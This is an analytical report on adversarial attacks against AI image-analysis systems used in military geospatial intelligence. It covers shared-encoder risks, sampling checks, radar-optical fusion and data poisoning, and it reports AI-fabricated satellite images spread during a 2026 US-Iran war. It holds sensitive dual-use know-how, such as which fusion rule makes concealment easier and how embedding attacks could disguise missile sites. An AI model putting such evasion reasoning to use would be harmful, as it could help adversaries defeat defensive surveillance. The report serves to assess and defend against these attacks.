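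Some intelligence products already reach users without a human check. In June 2025, Whitworth said that NGA had adopted a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), for products that "no human hands" had helped to prepare or send out, Breaking Defense reported. In May 2026, Bredenkamp promised that humans would stay in the loop on the most important decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a commander can make the final decision and still rely on a report that nobody has compared with the image.

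Gina Hurtado, who manages an NGA programme for modernising analysis, says that detectors now find far more objects than analysts can validate, according to USGIF's *Mission Focus*. She proposes arranging models in a hierarchy. If one model checks another's detections, the two should not share an encoder, because a perturbation that changes the shared features could cause errors in both.

Analysts can catch a false alarm more easily than a missed object. If an attack makes the software report a tank in an empty field, the analyst can open the image and see that the field is empty, but if the attack hides a real tank, nothing prompts anyone to open the image. Manual scanning would catch the missed tank. Pierson wants to reverse the present arrangement by making automated detection the standard first pass and requiring analysts to justify scanning manually. That would probably save a great deal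 of labour, but it would also remove the routine scanning that catches missed objects.

Opening a random sample of the images without detections would restore part of it. Suppose that analysts open 2% of them, and that an attacker hides the same launcher in 30 successive images. The chance that an analyst opens at least one is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

Checking a small sample of images would therefore give a fair chance of exposing a long campaign, but little chance of catching a single altered image on the day of an attack. In both cases, the analyst would also have to notice the launcher in the sampled image.

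Targeting can require finer distinctions than general monitoring. Pierson explains that an analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while a targeting team may have to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tank types, because the difference has legal and military consequences. In the linear example from the first section, the budget an attacker needs is proportional to the distance between the clean score and the decision threshold. If the scores for two similar tanks are four times closer to the threshold than the scores for a tank and a truck, an attacker needs only a quarter of the budget to make the software confuse the two tanks. No published experiment appears to have measured this on satellite images.

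Pierson also complains that approval processes freeze models, which makes them obsolete as opponents modify their equipment or camouflage. An adversary can exploit this weakness without any knowledge of machine learning. A frozen model also helps a more sophisticated attacker, because a perturbation computed once keeps working until the next update.

### A model in orbit and a model on paper

Prithvi is the clearest case of a geospatial foundation model in use outside the laboratory. Researchers from Adelaide University and the SmartSat Cooperative Research Centre uploaded a compressed version to an Australian satellite, Kanyini, and to a computing payload on the International Space Station, and tested it on a civil task, detecting floods and clouds. NASA describes this as the first deployment of a geospatial foundation model in orbit, but does not mention any adversarial test in its account.

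The engineering reasons for using such a model in orbit would apply equally to a military satellite. Satellites have too little bandwidth for frequent large software updates. With a foundation model already on board, operators can add a task by sending up a small decoder instead of a new network. But if someone discovers an attack on the encoder after launch, replacing the encoder will be slow and expensive. Compression altered Prithvi's weights, so the public model is a close but inexact surrogate for the one in orbit. Only an experiment could show how well perturbations transfer between them.

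Pierson recommends onboard processing so that satellites can detect objects, set priorities and filter images before sending them down. The painted false cloud was meant to exploit this kind of filtering. A satellite operator could reduce the risk by storing a small preview of each discarded image, or by transmitting a random share of the discarded images in full.

A much larger project, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Embedding Model, is still only a proposal. Mark Munsell, whom NGA had earlier named as its chief AI officer, argued for it in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief (2025). The model would turn every kind of data the agency holds, including optical, radar and thermal images, maps and written reports, into vectors in one space. A T-72 in a radar image, the same tank in an optical image and the words "T-72 tank" in a report would have nearly the same vector. Analysts could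 then search the world's imagery by typing a description.

Munsell expects some features of the model to respond to surface-to-air missile sites even when the sites are camouflaged in optical images, because heat and radar echoes would reveal them. That would make ordinary camouflage less effective, but the model would have to learn to rely on radar when it conflicts with the optical image, which the training he describes does not guarantee. An attacker who obtained the encoder could also move a missile site's vector towards that of the written description "farm buildings", much as GeoThreat moved images towards the features of another scene. Keeping the model and its data classified would make this attack harder.

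### Tasks that fail together

A shared encoder changes how errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agency has five tasks, such as finding ships, aircraft and launchers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one encoder, which would ruin every task built on it.

| | Five separate encoders | One shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 41% | 10% |
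| Chance that all five fail | 0.001% | 10% |

The average damage is the same. The agency with a shared encoder will probably have fewer failures, but when one occurs, nothing else in the system is likely to reveal it. Sharing lets the agency repair all five tasks by hardening one encoder, but it also gives an attacker more reason to spend time and money on that encoder.

The DINOv2 examples in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* suggest that an attack aimed at a single head doesn't make every task fail. To do that, an attacker has to target the encoder itself, which is also the natural choice for an attacker who doesn't know the heads.

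Models on the same software platform can use different encoders. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the interface through which commanders use Maven and other data, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. If its models remain as varied as Whitworth described, a perturbation computed for one may not affect the rest. But a false detection can spread to every user of the platform, and staff may mistake its appearance in several tools for independent confirmation.

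### Checking with a second sensor

Comparing optical and radar images is one of the better checks against both camouflage and tampering. Ships, for example, stand out clearly in radar images, while optical images help identify their type. An article in The Cipher Brief on combining the two concludes that anyone who wants to hide effectively must now defeat both kinds of sensor at once.

How much harder that is depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same occasions. Let p be the chance of fooling the optical system, q the chance of fooling the radar system, and ρ the correlation between the two outcomes. The chance of fooling both is

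P(both) = pq + ρ √[ p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ]

With invented rates of p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, this simplifies to 0.21 × (1 + ρ). If the outcomes are independent, the attacker fools both systems 21% of the time. If every success against the radar coincides with one against the optical system, the figure rises to its maximum of 30%, because the attacker cannot fool both systems more often than the harder one. The figure can also fall below 21%, since a change that fools one system may expose the attacker to the other. For example, a corner reflector that confuses the radar may be visible in the optical image.

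The rule for combining the answers makes a larger difference than the correlation. The table shows the chance that a real object goes unreported.

| Rule | Independent outcomes | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Report the object if either system detects it | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Report the object only if both systems detect it | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Requiring the sensors to agree reduces false alarms, which helps an agency that has too many detections to validate. But it also lets an adversary hide an object by fooling whichever sensor is easier to fool, and in this case it makes concealment more likely than using the optical system alone. Requiring agreement is safer against an adversary who wants to create a false target, because the adversary must then fool all the sensors. An agency could send every disagreement to an analyst, but this would add work.

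The two systems are likely to fail together if they share a weak point. An intruder in the archive might edit both files. Training both networks on the same faulty labels could give them the same blind spot. A single encoder that mixes the two images is also a risk. In Yu and colleagues' change-detection tests, altering one of two images also corrupted the labels for the untouched one. Using separate networks and combining only their answers would provide a more independent check. The images must still be taken close together in time, because a launcher in the morning's optical image may have driven away before the radar satellite passes.

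### He's warning and the case for simpler deception

Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the most direct argument that attacks on image-analysis AI threaten international security. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns of what she calls counter-AI threats to satellite analysis. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), a conference summary of the argument, lists four: poisoning the training data, evading a finished model, inferring what its training data contained, and extracting a copy of the model. She is particularly concerned about arms control, where governments and independent experts use satellite images to watch nuclear sites.

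The threats can reinforce one another. An adversary who queries a secret model enough to extract a usable copy can use that copy to compute adversarial perturbations. An adversary who learns which images the model was trained on may discover which sites an agency watches. The proposed defence is correspondingly broad, covering control over data and models, more robust software, better monitoring by the satellites, staff training, adaptable risk management and plans for when something goes wrong.

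Her case is persuasive about what could happen but weaker on how likely each possibility is. The experiments she cites on evading overhead recognition include those by Czaja, Adhikari and Du and their colleagues, who attacked ordinary classifiers and detectors in simulations or from at most 60 metres up. Nuclear sites are also large and fixed, and analysts study them repeatedly. FAS's *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* advises analysts to establish a site's context before collecting and interpreting images. A perturbation in one image would do little to mislead an analyst who works this way, though it would matter more in an automated search for undiscovered sites.

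RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, considers it unlikely that an opponent could inject noise directly into a remote sensor, which leaves physical patches as the main alternative. It compares the situation to the Second World War, when both sides adopted radio and radar even though each could develop devices to counter them. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) argues that military AI creates more room for human error rather than a new kind of vulnerability. That argument fits attacks that hide objects from detection software, because they cause harm only if someone trusts the software when it detects nothing.

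Traditional deception also has practical advantages. A net, a tunnel or a dummy launcher works without any knowledge of the model, and can fool a person as well as a network. A good decoy can include metal parts and a heater to deceive radar and thermal sensors, and it still works after the developer updates the encoder. None of these sources compares the costs directly, but an army already has people who can build decoys, while an optimised attack needs machine-learning specialists, a good surrogate model and either access to files or repeated tests from the air.

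The sceptical argument is strong for attacks that alter the scene being imaged and weaker for attacks that alter stored files. Small digital changes have defeated nearly every undefended network that researchers have attacked with full access to the model, and public encoders make that access easier to approximate. The difficulty of breaking in protects a military archive, but an intruder who succeeds and wants to stay unnoticed for months might well prefer a subtle perturbation to removing an image or substituting an outdated one.

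### Fabricated images in the US-Iran war

Publishing fake satellite images is an easier method, with documented cases from the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that was under way in March 2026. Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images that it said showed American radar equipment destroyed at a base in Qatar. In *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, Chopra (2026) reports for the news agency AFP that researchers found the fake was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the previous year. It received millions of views, even though a row of cars stood in identical positions in the original and the fake.

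Another fake image purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved the real ones elsewhere. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and AFP found an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their images. Its maker did not need a decoy or satellite access to fabricate evidence that a decoy had worked.

These images were meant to deceive the public, so their makers did not have to compute a gradient or know anything about a detector. An adversarial perturbation misleads software while the picture stays truthful to a human eye. Analysts can expose a fabricated scene by comparing it with a genuine image of the same place, as the satellite company Vantor did when pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger appeared online. Comparing a perturbed image with a genuine one might reveal nothing unless the analyst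 subtracts one file from the other.

Fabricated imagery does not yet seem to be routine. Frank Backes, who heads a group through which space companies share security information, said it had not "become a common norm", according to ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*. Executives in the same report argue that plentiful satellite imagery makes false claims easier to disprove. Fake pictures on social media are less of a threat to an intelligence agency that collects its own images than to the public. This difference in risk would shrink if agencies followed Pierson's advice to start their analysis with commercial and open sources, although she would still have them check the results against classified intelligence.

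The public record contains fabricated images, disabled satellite modems and 2023 reports, cited by He, of electromagnetic interference over Crimea. None of these required an optimised perturbation. The lack of a documented attack using one is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack would leave an ordinary-looking image and a missing detection, and an agency that discovered it would have good reason to keep it secret. An agency could search for past attacks by running archived images through a second, unrelated encoder and comparing suspicious files with copies stored closer to the sensor.
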